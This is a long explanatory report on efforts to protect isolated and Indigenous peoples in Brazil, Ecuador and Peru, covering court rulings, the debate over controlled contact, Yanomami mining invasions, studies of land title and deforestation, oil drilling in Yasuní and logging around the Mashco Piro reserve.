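Brazil's Supreme Court first took up the protection of isolated peoples during the pandemic, and in July 2020 it ordered the government to set up health cordons around their territories (Godoy, Santana and Oliveira, 2021). In 2022 APIB, the national federation of Indigenous organisations, brought a wider case, ADPF 991, over the government's failure to protect them at all. The government's lawyers replied that other legal routes existed, that money was limited and that judges could not reorganise FUNAI.

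In November 2022 Justice Edson Fachin ordered the government to renew the restriction orders, step up surveillance and report on each territory at risk. The government complied poorly. According to Pol and Barros, APIB repeatedly showed that FUNAI had renewed orders late, skipped patrols and left posts short of staff. In May 2024 Fachin found the government's plan inadequate and sent it back. The government submitted a fuller plan that July, with dates for expeditions and reopening posts, and the court has supervised it since.

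Results by late 2026 were mixed. Loggers and land-grabbers want the land of the isolated Kawahiva in Mato Grosso, and the court had demanded an emergency plan to remove intruders and a timetable for demarcation. Surveyors finished marking the boundary in 2026, more than 27 years after FUNAI confirmed that the group existed. Combate Racismo Ambiental's *Vitória* (2026) reports that in August the demarcation lacked only the president's signature. Revista Amazônia's *Funai assina acordo para demarcar no chão a TI Apiaká do Pontal* (2026) reports that FUNAI signed an agreement in November to mark out another territory with isolated people, which covers 982,000 hectares.

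Removing intruders has proved harder. At Cachoeira Seca, home to an Arara group that FUNAI contacted in 1987, hundreds of outside families have stayed since the territory received final approval in 2016. In April 2026, the federation APIB asked the court to order their immediate removal and to set up a body to monitor the government's work (*Poder Judiciário Carta ATL 2026*, 2026). The court pressed the government in June, and FUNAI answered that it lacked the money to compensate the families, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF cobra retirada de invasores de terra indígena* (2026).

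Ituna-Itatá was one of the territories in APIB's original request. Revista Amazônia's *Força Nacional volta à Terra Indígena Ituna-Itatá, no Pará* (2026) reports that four years later inspectors found intruders and illegal roads there, and that the government sent the National Force, a federal police reserve, for 180 days. Because the deployment is temporary, intruders can wait for it to end.

The court got its clearest result at Tanaru. In October 2025 Fachin gave the government 90 days to propose a permanent nature reserve there, partly to protect the dead man's archaeological traces. Justiça em Foco's *Ação da APIB ao STF assegurou criação do Parque Nacional* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the territory had become a national park. The Kawahiva, who are still alive, did not yet have final title to their land. The government had no settled families to compensate at Tanaru, whereas it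 has hundreds at Cachoeira Seca. A court can order a government to act, but it cannot supply the money or the police, and in this case it has mostly had to repeat its requests.

### The dispute over controlled contact

In June 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill questioned the whole policy in a *Science* editorial, *Protecting isolated tribes*. They argued that governments should start "controlled contact" once they had a well-organised plan. According to Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, they based their case on the claims that small isolated populations could not last, for genetic, immunological and political reasons, and that isolated people would welcome contact once they knew that outsiders would not enslave or massacre them.

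The two developed the argument with Dylan Kesler in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (2016). Peoples in Brazil had been, on average, more than five times larger earlier in the twentieth century than when peaceful contact began. On these figures, most of the loss came from raids and untreated infections while they were still avoiding outsiders, so isolation had not kept them safe. The earlier figures are estimates, since nobody could count these peoples at the time, but the danger is real, as in the Tanaru massacres.

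They advised governments to leave a group alone and watch it by satellite if it was growing. If it was not, they advised making contact if governments could organise it well, and otherwise strengthening the group's protection while preparing for contact.

Opponents disputed the claim that contact could be safe and also objected to the proposal in principle. Survival International replied that the contacts Hill and Walker had cited as safe had been catastrophic. Brazzil published a reply stating that "there is never absolute control in contact situations", even when a team has everything it needs. The journalist Jo Griffin reported that FUNAI experts called the proposal a violation of isolated peoples' right to determine their own lives. The journalist David Hill (not Kim Hill) made a similar case in *Scientists Must Let World’s Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions* (2015).

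Some of the strongest opposition came from Indigenous people with isolated neighbours. The Guajajara of Maranhão, who share their forest with isolated Awá-Guajá, rejected the plan in The Independent's *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns*. Hill and Walker had called the belief that leaving people alone protected them an "illusion".

FUNAI's practice was less absolute than this exchange suggests. In June 2014 a group of about 40 Txapanawa, who had fled violence in Peru, approached government officials at a village on the Envira River. Some soon developed respiratory infections, but the government reported no deaths. *Some Isolated Tribes in the Amazon Are Initiating Contact* (Wallace 2015) found that officials in Brazil and Peru were rethinking their policies after such encounters. In 2019 Bruno Pereira himself led an expedition, with medical staff, to contact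 a Korubo group in the Javari Valley, because FUNAI feared a deadly clash with the neighbouring Matis. Both sides therefore accept contact in some emergencies, but they disagree about whether a small population that isn't growing counts as one.

#### What the satellites show

Satellite studies help answer that question because people who farm leave clearings that can be measured from space. *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia* (Kesler and Walker, 2015) located 28 isolated villages in four Brazilian states and estimated that they held more than 1,700 people. The 2016 study followed eight groups in Brazil and nearby countries for 10 to 14 years. One, in the Brazilian state of Acre, had about 50 hectares of cleared land and perhaps 400 people, and was growing. The other seven each had between 2.6 and 13.3 hectares of cleared land. At nine people per hectare,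 none had more than about 120 members, and none showed sizeable growth. The study classed all seven as critically endangered and called the no-contact policy misguided.

Seven years later, in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (2023), Walker and three other colleagues estimated that the Acre group, who speak a Pano language, numbered 500 to 1,000 people in at least four clusters of longhouses. They wrote that this gave "tentative empirical support for current no-contact policies". Walker had partly reversed his view, but he still thought that small groups without neighbours to marry were in great danger.

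The area cleared in Acre grew by 17 percent a year, doubling in under four and a half years. Contacted Amazonian populations recovering from epidemics grow by 3 or 4 percent a year, and even at 4 percent they take almost 18 years to double, so births alone can hardly explain the clearings. Steel tools, which let each family clear more forest, may account for much of the difference. *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia* (Walker, Hamilton and Groth, 2014) reports that FUNAI attributed the group's earlier growth to people fleeing there from other areas. According to the 2023 study, large-scale immigration is unlikely because the other groups nearby are so small. But if FUNAI was right, the clearings would be evidence of danger elsewhere as well as of success in Acre.

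Small groups are just as hard to assess. The 2016 study's worst case was an isolated Yanomami village near gold miners, which its residents had abandoned in late 2014. Later images showed that they had moved about 13 kilometres away and had large new gardens. By 2023 they had two communal houses with 23 family sections, up from 16 in one house. A government that acted on the 2016 diagnosis would have sent a contact team to people who were managing without one. A small village on the Peruvian side of the border cleared more land than usual in 2016 and 2017, but then the satellites recorded nothing for five years. Its people may have died, moved or given up farming.

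#### What the evidence can settle

Unplanned contact has killed large shares of many peoples. Constant medical care probably prevents most of these deaths, although the best results come from a few dozen people in Paraguay. Walker's equation, which reflects ordinary contacts rather than ideal ones, still predicted that contact in 2015 would kill one person in ten.

Small size alone does not rule out a group's survival in isolation. Walker, Kesler and Hill themselves thought that a group of only 30 to 50 people could recover after contact if it did not shrink further. The danger comes from intruders and from having no one to marry outside the group. Satellite images can show whether a farming village is clearing less land, but not why, or what would have happened to the same people after contact.

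A government's ability to carry out a well-organised contact depends partly on its budget. Hill and his co-authors wrote that a medical team must commit to staying for years or even decades. FUNAI, which would have to pay for the doctors, has struggled to keep guard posts staffed. Where isolation is failing for lack of money, contact would therefore often fail for the same reason. Walker, Kesler and Hill argued that a people's rights become easier to defend after contact, but the Arara of Cachoeira Seca have been in contact since 1987 and still have hundreds of outside families on their land.

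Satellites cannot measure what isolated people want, so the 2016 study relied on interviews with people after contact. They all said that fear of slavery and extermination had been the main reason they stayed isolated, and that they wanted steel tools and trade. Those who stayed in the forest could not be interviewed and may see it differently. Glenn Shepard, an anthropologist whom Oliveira interviewed, says that some isolated groups keep up distant exchanges with their neighbours, so a group can want goods without wanting a permanent relationship. In November 2026 a group of Awá-Guajá approached a Guajajara village in Maranhão, accepted food and went back into the forest.

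## The Yanomami territory in Brazil and what legal title achieves

Outsiders remain in Cachoeira Seca despite its final legal title. The Yanomami territory, on Brazil's border with Venezuela, shows more fully what legal title achieves, because its boundary has stayed the same since 1992 while its protection has collapsed and recovered. About 30,000 people live there, mostly Yanomami with a few hundred Ye'kwana, in a forest about the size of Portugal. Much of it has no roads, so miners and nurses arrive by river or plane.

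### The first gold rush and the fight for a boundary

Gold miners arrived in large numbers in 1987. By the end of the decade 30,000 to 40,000 were working in and around Yanomami land, several times the number of Yanomami there. They flew in to airstrips they had cut in the forest and, at Paapiú, to one the army had lengthened for a border-security programme. The government also made the invasion deadlier in 1987, when FUNAI sent doctors, missionaries and anthropologists out of the area. Malaria and influenza then spread with almost no one to treat them.

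Nobody counted the dead at the time. Survival International, which campaigned for the Yanomami, estimates that a fifth of those living in Brazil died within seven years. That would be about 2,000 people out of a population of roughly 10,000. Other estimates are as low as about 1,000.

The government first responded, in 1989, by shrinking the territory to nineteen separate patches, which together covered about 30 percent of the land the Yanomami used. It left the forest between them open to mining. A Brazilian group founded in 1978 by the photographer Claudia Andujar, the anthropologist Bruce Albert and the missionary Carlo Zacquini had been asking for a single continuous territory. Davi Kopenawa, a Yanomami shaman, took the demand to Europe and the United States. Army officers objected that a large Indigenous territory on the border would threaten national security.

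Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, wanted foreign goodwill before Rio de Janeiro hosted the Earth Summit in June 1992. He had airstrips dynamited, sent police to remove the miners and, in May 1992, signed the decree that gave final approval to the whole territory. Foreign pressure helped secure the boundary, but no foreign government took on a duty to defend it afterwards.

Title did not stop the killing immediately. In 1993 miners murdered sixteen Yanomami from the village of Haximu, just across the Venezuelan border, and Brazilian courts later convicted several of the miners of genocide. Miners kept returning, but in smaller numbers, and gold was cheap, falling below $300 an ounce by 2000. An independent health organisation took over care in much of the territory with federal money and sharply reduced malaria. Malaria began to rise again when the government took back the service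 in 2004.

### The second invasion

By the middle of the 2010s FUNAI had closed its guard posts in the territory for lack of money and staff, and in 2018 a federal court ordered it to reopen them. Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019. As a congressman in 1993 he had tried to cancel the Yanomami decree, and in 2020 his government sent Congress a bill to allow mining on Indigenous land. Both attempts failed, so mining in the territory remained illegal, but miners had good reason to expect that nobody would enforce the law.

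From October 2018, the Hutukara Yanomami Association and the Instituto Socioambiental, a Brazilian research and campaign group, used satellite images to track mining damage. Their figures cover all the land miners had torn up so far, including abandoned pits.

| Date | Mined area (hectares) | Average gold price that year (US$ per ounce) |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 2018 | 1,236 | 1,270 |
| December 2020 | 2,234 | 1,770 |
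| December 2021 | 3,272 | 1,800 |
| December 2022 | 5,053 | 1,800 |
| December 2023 | 5,432 | 1,940 |

The price of gold rose by about 40 percent between 2018 and 2020, which must have drawn miners in. But the price then stayed almost flat for two years while the mined area more than doubled, so it does not account for the speed of the invasion in 2021 and 2022, when the state did little to stop it. Hutukara estimated that 20,000 miners were in the territory by then, or two for every three residents.

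In May 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the government to remove the miners. Police and soldiers carried out short raids, and the miners waited or moved to another river. At Homoxi the miners seized the airstrip and turned the health post into a fuel store. Mosquitoes bred in the standing water in their pits, and recorded malaria cases rose from about 10,000 in 2018 to about 20,000 a year in 2020 and 2021. Sick adults could not hunt or tend gardens, and children went hungry. The news site Sumaúma, using official records, counted 570 deaths of children under five from preventable causes between 2019 and 2022.

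### The health emergency and the removals

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in January 2023, and his health ministry declared an emergency in the territory on the 20th. The air force restricted flights, which cut off the miners' fuel and food, and thousands of them left within weeks. Later that year the armed forces scaled back their support and some miners returned. Even so, the mined area grew by only 379 hectares in 2023, compared with 1,781 in 2022.

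Health figures improved much more slowly than the mining figures. The ministry recorded 343 Yanomami deaths in 2022 and 363 in 2023, and just over half of those recorded in the first eleven months of 2023 were of children under five. The ministry argued that the 2022 figure was too low because clinics had been shut. Malaria figures are also hard to compare over time, because testing increased. Recorded cases rose 27 percent, from 14,450 in the first half of 2023 to 18,310 in the first half of 2024, but health teams did 73 percent more tests, so the share of tests that found malaria fell by about a quarter. Deaths from all causes fell from 213 to 155 between the same two periods.

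In early 2024 the government set aside 1.2 billion reais for the year, about 40,000 for each resident, and opened a permanent office in Boa Vista, the nearest city, to coordinate police, military and health work. By the government's count, the area of active mining fell from 4,570 hectares in March 2024 to fewer than 100 by late 2025. These figures leave out abandoned pits, so they can't simply be treated as a continuation of Hutukara's. Mining shrank even though it had become far more profitable, with the average gold price passing $3,000 an ounce over the same period.

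The removals work by making it expensive to supply a mine. Between July and October 2026, federal teams carried out 1,391 actions and put ten aircraft and fifteen airstrips out of use, according to Brasil de Fato's *Ações federais retiram 10 aeronaves e 15 pistas do garimpo* (2026). They also destroyed 67 camps and 14 mining rafts, and Vilanova (2026), in *Garimpo ilegal*, puts the miners' losses at more than 67 million reais. By then, the teams had put 108 airstrips and 64 aircraft out of use since the start of 2024, or about three airstrips and two aircraft a month. The rate in mid-2026 was slightly higher, so miners were evidently still trying to get in after more than two years of losses.

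At a July 2026 hearing, senators heard of progress on Indigenous health and against illegal mining (Senado Notícias, *Subcomissão Yanomami aponta avanços em saúde indígena e combate ao garimpo*, 2026). But some of the harm has outlasted the mines. *Garimpo inunda terra Yanomami com armas e causa mortes* (Borges, 2026) found that guns and armed conflict remained in the territory, and that the victims came from the regions miners had invaded most heavily.

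The 2026 election showed how closely miners watch the presidency. Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, finished ahead of Lula in the first round on 4 October. Miners then began phoning young Yanomami to say they were coming back and to offer them money to clear airstrips, according to complaints described in *Yanomami denunciam invasões de garimpeiros perto do 2º turno* (Borges, 2026). One Yanomami association told the police that miners were already dividing up plots, and Hutukara's president, Dário Kopenawa, said that flights carrying miners had resumed. The law and the patrols were still the same at that point, and only the odds of who would control enforcement from January had changed. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79 percent to 48.21 percent, according to *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (Xinhua, 2026).

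Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), which has a foreword by Davi Kopenawa, calls laws "worthless without enforcement". The Yanomami case supports a slightly weaker claim. The 1992 decree kept nobody out by itself, but it stayed in force under a hostile president, and a later president who was willing to enforce it could send in the police at once, without having to survey a boundary, buy out farmers or argue about whose land it was. Removal has been far slower at Cachoeira Seca, where outside families have settled. Miners with rafts and tents are easier to expel than farmers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of title.

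### Does title protect forest?

One territory cannot show what would have happened without a title, so several studies have compared many territories to estimate the effect. They use forest cover as the outcome because satellites have recorded it for decades.

In *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi compared land just inside and just outside the borders of Indigenous territories between 1982 and 2016. Forest on the two sides is similar, so a sudden difference in deforestation at the border is probably due to the border itself. They found less deforestation inside the border once a president had given final approval, the step that confers full property rights. They found no such effect in territories that had not reached that step. Loggers kept out of a territory may cut more trees next to it, which would exaggerate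 the difference.

*Indigenous land rights and deforestation*, a 2017 paper by Ariel BenYishay and colleagues, had reported the opposite result. It studied a Brazilian programme that began formalising Indigenous territories in 1995 and eventually covered more than 40 million hectares. Because some communities got their boundaries earlier than others, the study could compare similar communities with and without formal rights. Satellite measures of greenness showed no effect from formalisation, even where the programme also paid for surveillance.

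The largest effect comes from Peru. In *Titling indigenous communities protects forests in the Peruvian Amazon*, also from 2017, Allen Blackman and colleagues studied communities that received title between 2002 and 2005. They compared each community with itself over time and with others still waiting for title, and found that title cut forest clearing by more than three-quarters and lesser disturbance by about two-thirds in the year of the award and the year after.

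These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Baragwanath and Bayi isolated final approval, while BenYishay's team studied a wider programme of formalisation. The greenness images that go back to the early 1980s are also too coarse to show a small clearing, with pixels several kilometres across. The Peruvian result covers two years soon after officials had visited, when loggers may have been cautious, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

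Pressure on the land matters at least as much. BenYishay's team found that the communities they studied were losing little forest with or without formal rights. If a territory of 100,000 hectares loses 50 hectares a year and title halves that, it saves 25 hectares a year, which a satellite study could easily miss. If ranchers were clearing 2,000 hectares a year, halving the loss would save 1,000. A study that finds no effect in remote forest is therefore weak evidence of what title would do on a frontier.

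Newer studies have not settled the matter. Baragwanath and Bayi, with Nilesh Shinde, reported in 2023 that forest was also more likely to grow back on cleared land inside fully titled Brazilian territories. In Indonesia, Sebastian Kraus and colleagues found in 2021 that granting community forest titles had not yet reduced deforestation overall. Averages over several decades also hide shorter swings. *Brazilian Amazon indigenous territories under deforestation pressure*, published by Celso Silva-Junior and colleagues in 2023, is the study closest to the Yanomami experience. It found that deforestation inside Brazil's Amazonian Indigenous territories was 195 percent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2013–2018, and reached 30 percent further in from the borders. Brazil had a new government in those later years, while few titles had changed.

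None of these studies measures autonomy. By the end of 2022, just before the health emergency, miners had torn up 5,053 hectares of the Yanomami territory, about 0.05 percent of its roughly 9.7 million hectares. A study of forest cover would have rated the territory almost perfectly protected while its children were dying of malaria and hunger. Satellite images also don't show the mercury that miners use to extract gold. Researchers from Fiocruz, a federal health institute, tested hair from nearly 300 people in nine Yanomami villages in 2022 and found mercury in every sample.

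Forest loss can mislead in the other direction too. The isolated people in Acre cleared more land as their numbers grew, and a community with secure title may decide to plant more gardens or sell some timber. Deforestation is a fair warning sign where outsiders are known to be doing the cutting, but it is much weaker evidence of who makes the decisions in a territory.

### The dispute over the 1988 "time frame"

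The Yanomami were living on their land in 1988 and received their decree in 1992. Other peoples had lost their land before 1988, and since the 2000s farming interests have argued that these peoples should have no claim to it. Under the "time frame" rule, a people can claim only land that it occupied, or was actively disputing, on 5 October 1988, the day the current constitution took effect. Supporters say that farmers who bought land in good faith need to know it is safe from new claims. Opponents reply that the rule rewards those who drove people out before that date.

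The Supreme Court rejected the rule in September 2023. Congress responded by writing it into Law 14,701 and overrode Lula's veto that December. Cimi's *Nota Técnica* (2026), a legal analysis by the Catholic Church's Indigenous council, quotes the law as barring claims to land lost before the cut-off "independentemente da causa" (whatever the cause), which would include land lost through massacre. The court struck the rule down again in December 2025. Only one justice, André Mendonça, voted to keep it, according to Mayer Brown's *Brazil’s Supreme Court Concludes Ruling on the Indigenous Time Limit Doctrine* (2026). He relied on the will of Congress.

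The same judgment made some claims harder to enforce. Outsiders who hold land in good faith may stay until the government has paid them, and some can claim payment for the land as well as their buildings. Renata Corrêa Vieira, a lawyer at the Instituto Socioambiental, warned in Courthouse News' *Brazil Supreme Court strikes down Indigenous land time-limit doctrine for second time* (2025) that Indigenous peoples would not get their land back without a huge compensation budget, which the government does not have.

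Cimi points out that the ruling also requires any later enlargement of a territory to be proportionate to the population living there. A people that had lost most of its members to an epidemic would have a weaker case for more land. The court kept a clause that puts national defence policy above Indigenous peoples' use of their land, although it required prior consultation. Army officers made a similar security argument against the Yanomami boundary before 1992.

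The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. The court began hearing appeals in June, but Chief Justice Edson Fachin paused the hearings so that it could consider a related case on evictions together with the appeals. The hearings resumed on 7 August. Crítica's *STF julga recursos contra partes da decisão que anulou marco temporal* (2026) reported that day that two justices had voted to keep most of the judgment and give the government 180 days to comply. A week later another justice asked for more time, and the court suspended the case again, according to Brasil de Fato's *STF suspende julgamento de recursos sobre o Marco Temporal* (2026).

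Congress is trying to amend the constitution so that the court cannot strike down the rule. The Senate approved the amendment on 9 December 2025, and the lower house was considering it in October 2026, according to *Por que e como a PEC 48/2023, que institui o marco temporal* (Ventura Fernández, 2026). An amendment needs three-fifths of the votes in each house, in two rounds, but a president cannot veto it, so Lula's re-election does not block it. The court might still do so. Deborah Duprat, a former federal prosecutor, told Andreoni (2025), in *Brazil’s Supreme Court votes to affirm Indigenous land rights*, that six of the ten justices had voted to treat these land rights as a part of the constitution that lawmakers cannot remove.

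The amendment would probably not change the Yanomami boundary, since their presence in 1988, the cut-off date, is beyond doubt. Isolated peoples without a finished demarcation are at greater risk. FUNAI did not confirm that the Kawahiva existed until about a decade after that date, and they cannot testify in court about where they were living in 1988.

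## Reserves beside oil fields and logging concessions in Ecuador and Peru

Brazil is still arguing over which land Indigenous peoples may claim, but Ecuador and Peru set land aside for isolated peoples more than twenty years ago. The trouble comes from the resources on and next to that land, mainly oil in Ecuador and timber in Peru. Ecuador's 2008 constitution bans all extraction in isolated peoples' territories and treats violations of their rights as ethnocide. Peru has had a law specifically to protect isolated peoples since 2006. Both governments have nonetheless licensed companies to work in forest that isolated people use.

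### Ecuador's intangible zone

The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in and around Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They are related to the Waorani, all of whom lived apart from outsiders until American missionaries began forcing contact on them in the late 1950s. According to Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples’ Rights Strikes at Oil Industry*, the oil company Texaco later worked with the missionaries to move Waorani groups off land that held oil. The Tagaeri and Taromenane stayed in the forest.

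In 1999 the government permanently closed part of that forest to extraction and named it the Tagaeri Taromenane Intangible Zone ("intangible" here means that nobody may exploit the land). It did not set the zone's boundaries until it issued a decree in 2007, according to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025). By then four activists had complained to an international human rights commission, which had asked Ecuador to protect the two peoples. The decree also created a 10-kilometre buffer around the zone, where the government restricts economic activity but does not ban it.

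The zone originally covered more than 700,000 hectares. The government enlarged it after a 2018 referendum, and EcoAméricas' *Court finds Ecuador violated rights of isolated tribes* gives its size as 819,000 hectares. The decree that enlarged the zone also allowed drilling platforms in the buffer, until Ecuador's Constitutional Court struck that part down in 2022.

Some of the country's largest oil fields lie close by, in areas the government calls Blocks 31 and 43. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave Block 43's oil in the ground if other countries paid Ecuador $3.6 billion, about half of what he expected the oil to earn. By 2013 they had paid about $13 million, less than 0.5% of that, and Correa gave up the plan.

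He then needed a legal way to drill. Article 57 of the constitution bans extraction in the territories of isolated peoples, without exception. Article 407 bans it in nature reserves and intangible zones, but the National Assembly can lift that ban by declaring, at the president's request, that a project is in the national interest. Whether he could drill legally therefore depended on whether isolated people used the oil fields. Inside Climate News found that in 2013 the government quietly changed its official maps to show that isolated groups no longer travelled through the fields of Block 43, and gave no justification. The government then announced that it would open the fields to drilling. The Assembly made the national-interest declaration that October, and a public company took over both blocks.

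The Armadillo field posed a different problem because it lies outside both the zone and its buffer. There was evidence of isolated people in the area, but the private company in charge argued that it should be free to look for oil there because the field was outside the protected boundaries.

### The attacks of 2003, 2006 and 2013

Oil companies built roads into the forest, and illegal loggers and settlers followed. In 2003 a group of Waorani killed a number of Taromenane, reportedly at the urging of illegal loggers. Several more people died in an attack in 2006, and nobody has established who carried it out. In 2013 Taromenane speared two elderly Waorani. Other Waorani retaliated by killing around thirty people and abducting two sisters aged about two and six. If the isolated groups numbered 300, which is only a guess, the retaliation killed about a tenth of them.

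Mongabay reported that at a hearing in 2022 the government argued that conflicts with the Waorani were outside its control and had nothing to do with oil. It accepted only that it should have investigated the first two attacks more thoroughly. The immediate motive in 2013 does seem to have been revenge. But drilling and logging had left the Waorani and their isolated relatives sharing less forest, which made encounters between them more likely. No one can say how much of the violence this explains.

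### The Tagaeri and Taromenane ruling

Before this case, the no-contact principle rested mostly on non-binding documents. The United Nations human rights office published guidelines on isolated peoples in 2012, and in 2016 the Organization of American States, which includes most countries of the Americas, adopted a declaration recognising their right to remain isolated. The UN special rapporteurs' letter to Peru, *AL PER 3/2023* (2023), summarises the standards. States should prevent forced contact and act before harm occurs, because acting afterwards is usually too late. They should match a territory's boundaries to the land its people actually use and surround it with a buffer and a health cordon.

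The American Convention on Human Rights is a treaty, so it binds its members. People who think a state has violated it can complain to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which investigates and makes recommendations. If the state ignores them, the Commission can send the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the twenty or so countries that accept its jurisdiction. The Convention does not mention isolated peoples, and the Court first ruled on what it requires of states towards them in *Tagaeri and Taromenane v. Ecuador*. The Court decided the case on 4 September 2024 and made the judgment public in March 2025, about nineteen years after the activists' complaint.

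The Court reasoned that a people's right to self-determination includes the choice to remain isolated. It judges whether a state has respected that choice by asking whether the state took the precautions needed to avoid contact and stopped others from forcing contact. Because the Tagaeri and Taromenane get everything they need from the forest, Ecuador's failure to keep intruders out also violated their rights to food, health, housing and a dignified life.

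In earlier cases, the Court had required governments to consult Indigenous peoples before approving projects on their land. Governments can't consult people who refuse contact, a problem that also arose with the Shompen of Great Nicobar. Auz explains in *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle* that the Court adapted the duty, so the state must treat the decision to stay isolated as the people's answer and take it into account in every project that might affect them.

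A state must also act with precaution, which means taking effective measures to prevent contact even when it does not know whether drilling will lead to it. The Court held that Ecuador failed to do this when the Assembly declared the drilling to be in the national interest, because nobody had taken account of sightings of isolated people in the area. Auz considers this new in human rights law, because courts had generally used precaution to interpret other duties rather than treating it as a duty that a state could breach.

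The judges thought the zone and its buffer could in principle protect the two peoples well, but they criticised the government for taking so long to draw the boundary and for failing to keep intruders out. They also held the government responsible for the deaths in 2013, because officials had known an attack was imminent, and for letting the two sisters grow up apart, at first in the care of the people who had attacked their community.

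Three of the seven judges dissented in part.

- **Humberto Sierra Porto** objected that the majority had based the duty of precaution on UN guidelines that are not law. He also feared that applying it to land nobody had yet exploited could forbid any activity anywhere in Ecuador that isolated people might one day visit.
- **Patricia Pérez Goldberg** pointed out that the Court had previously linked precaution to the rights to life, physical integrity and health. In her view the majority did not explain how it could also protect collective property.
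- **Nancy Hernández López**, the Court's president, questioned the evidence. The majority had relied largely on the experience of neighbouring Indigenous groups and had no anthropological studies of the isolated peoples themselves.

Hernández López (2024), in *Voto parcialmente disidente*, disagreed in particular with the finding on the rights to food, health and housing. Her objection has some merit, since some of the neighbours had been at war with the people whose lives they were describing. But a stricter rule of evidence would make these rights very hard to enforce, because the people who hold them will never testify and anthropologists are not allowed to visit them. Sierra Porto's worry is easier to answer in this case, because the majority was dealing with fields where people had reported sightings and did not extend the duty to the whole country.

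The Court ordered Ecuador to respect a 2023 vote against drilling in Block 43, remove oil equipment from the buffer where this would not damage the environment, and weigh the effects on isolated peoples before licensing new projects. A technical body must report on sightings every two years so that the government can decide whether the zone needs enlarging. Some campaigners had hoped the judges would order this themselves. David Suárez, a specialist on isolated peoples, told EcoAméricas that the government has so much discretion that its compliance could depend on politics. Penti Baihua, a leader of a Waorani community inside the zone, asked the government to listen to the isolated groups' neighbors, whose safety is also at stake.

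### The vote to leave Block 43's oil in the ground

In August 2023, about 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to keep the oil in Block 43 underground indefinitely. The Constitutional Court had already said that the state would then have one year to stop production at all 246 wells. The voters' decision was unusual for a country that relied on oil for much of its income. The block was producing about 55,000 barrels a day, worth about $1.2 billion a year at $60 a barrel.

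The government closed the first well only in August 2024, the month the one-year deadline expired, and planned to finish in 2029. A government committee, the Comité de Ejecución de la Voluntad Popular Yasuní-ITT, gave its view of the consequences in *Informe sobre impactos, puntos de atención y acciones ejecutadas* (2024). Oil was still flowing in May 2026. In *Ecuador failing to end Yasuni oil drilling*, Gabay (2026) interviewed the Waorani leader Juan Bay about the threat that continued drilling posed to the isolated groups.

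Ecuador has complied more readily with the easier parts of the Inter-American ruling. It funded a commission to carry out the orders and report back to the Court. The harder tasks remain, and the Court's undated list of outstanding measures, *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane Vs. Ecuador*, begins with the investigations into the killings of 2003 and 2006.

The government delayed ending oil drilling at Block 43 even though a national majority, the country's highest court and an international court had all told it to stop. Each could make further drilling embarrassing, but none of them ran the oil company, and every month of delay brought in money.

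### Peru's 2006 law

Peru has at least 25 isolated or recently contacted peoples, with about 7,500 members in total. For most of its history, the country had no law about them. In 2006, Congress passed Law 28736, which adopted the no-contact principle and allowed the government to create Indigenous reserves closed to outside activity, but the protection is weaker than this suggests.

Peru's law gives the reserves only "transitory" intangibility, which lasts as long as the people there remain isolated or in initial contact. Anyone who wants the land could therefore eventually benefit if its people gave up their isolation. In Brazil, a people keeps its constitutional land rights however much contact it has.

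Second, Article 5(c) lets the state grant rights to natural resources in a reserve when their exploitation is a "public necessity", a term the law does not define. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights objected, in its letter sending a Peruvian case to the Court (*Caso Nº 13.572*, 2024), that the exception contains no safeguards and does not require officials to consider whether the people in the reserve would survive. Congress had a practical reason to want the exception, because Camisea, the country's largest gas project, was already producing from a block that lay mostly inside a reserve for the Nahua, Nanti and other peoples.

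The third weakness is that reserves take a long time to create. Officials must recognise that a people exists and then study where it lives before a commission of ministries and other bodies votes on the reserve. The Sierra del Divisor Occidental reserve, approved in 2024, took almost two decades.

Peru's government defends its record. María Amelia Trigoso, who heads the Culture Ministry's office for isolated peoples, told Jabiel (2026), in *Aislados*, that no law before the current one had placed specific obligations on the state. Since then, the state has recognised 25 peoples and established eight reserves covering more than 4.5 million hectares, an area larger than Switzerland. Critics do not dispute these figures, but AIDESEP, the national federation of Amazonian Indigenous peoples, says at least ten more peoples are waiting for recognition. Julio Cusurichi, a Shipibo leader on its board,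 argues that forestry and other economic interests seem to come before isolated peoples' lives.

### The Madre de Dios reserve

The Mashco Piro are probably the largest isolated people in the world. They may number 750 or more, and they move through the forests of southeastern Peru and across the border into Brazil. They speak a variety of Yine, the language of some of their settled neighbours. Their ancestors retreated up the rivers at the end of the nineteenth century to escape the violence and forced labour of the rubber boom.

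FENAMAD, the federation of Indigenous peoples in the Madre de Dios region, began asking for a reserve in the 1990s. In 1999 it published a study that identified 2,428,613 hectares as part of the Mashco Piro's ancestral territory. In 2002 the government created a reserve of 829,941 hectares, or 34 percent of that area. Much of the remaining 1.6 million hectares became "permanent production forest", which the government divided into logging concessions the same year.

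One company, Maderera Canales Tahuamanu, started work in 2010 in two concessions on the Tahuamanu River. It defends its logging on the grounds that it holds every permit the state requires and that the state designated the forest for logging. For years it also had a certificate from the Forest Stewardship Council, an international body that certifies responsible forestry. The government later confirmed that FENAMAD had been largely right about the land. A study that WWF Peru carried out for the official process found isolated people living continuously outside the reserve, and recommended enlarging it to the east over an area that included both of the company's concessions. The government commission approved the study on 30 November 2016, but the reserve was not enlarged. AIDESEP's *En riesgo la vida y territorio del pueblo Mashco Piro* reports that loggers have since built more than 200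 kilometres of roads in the area.

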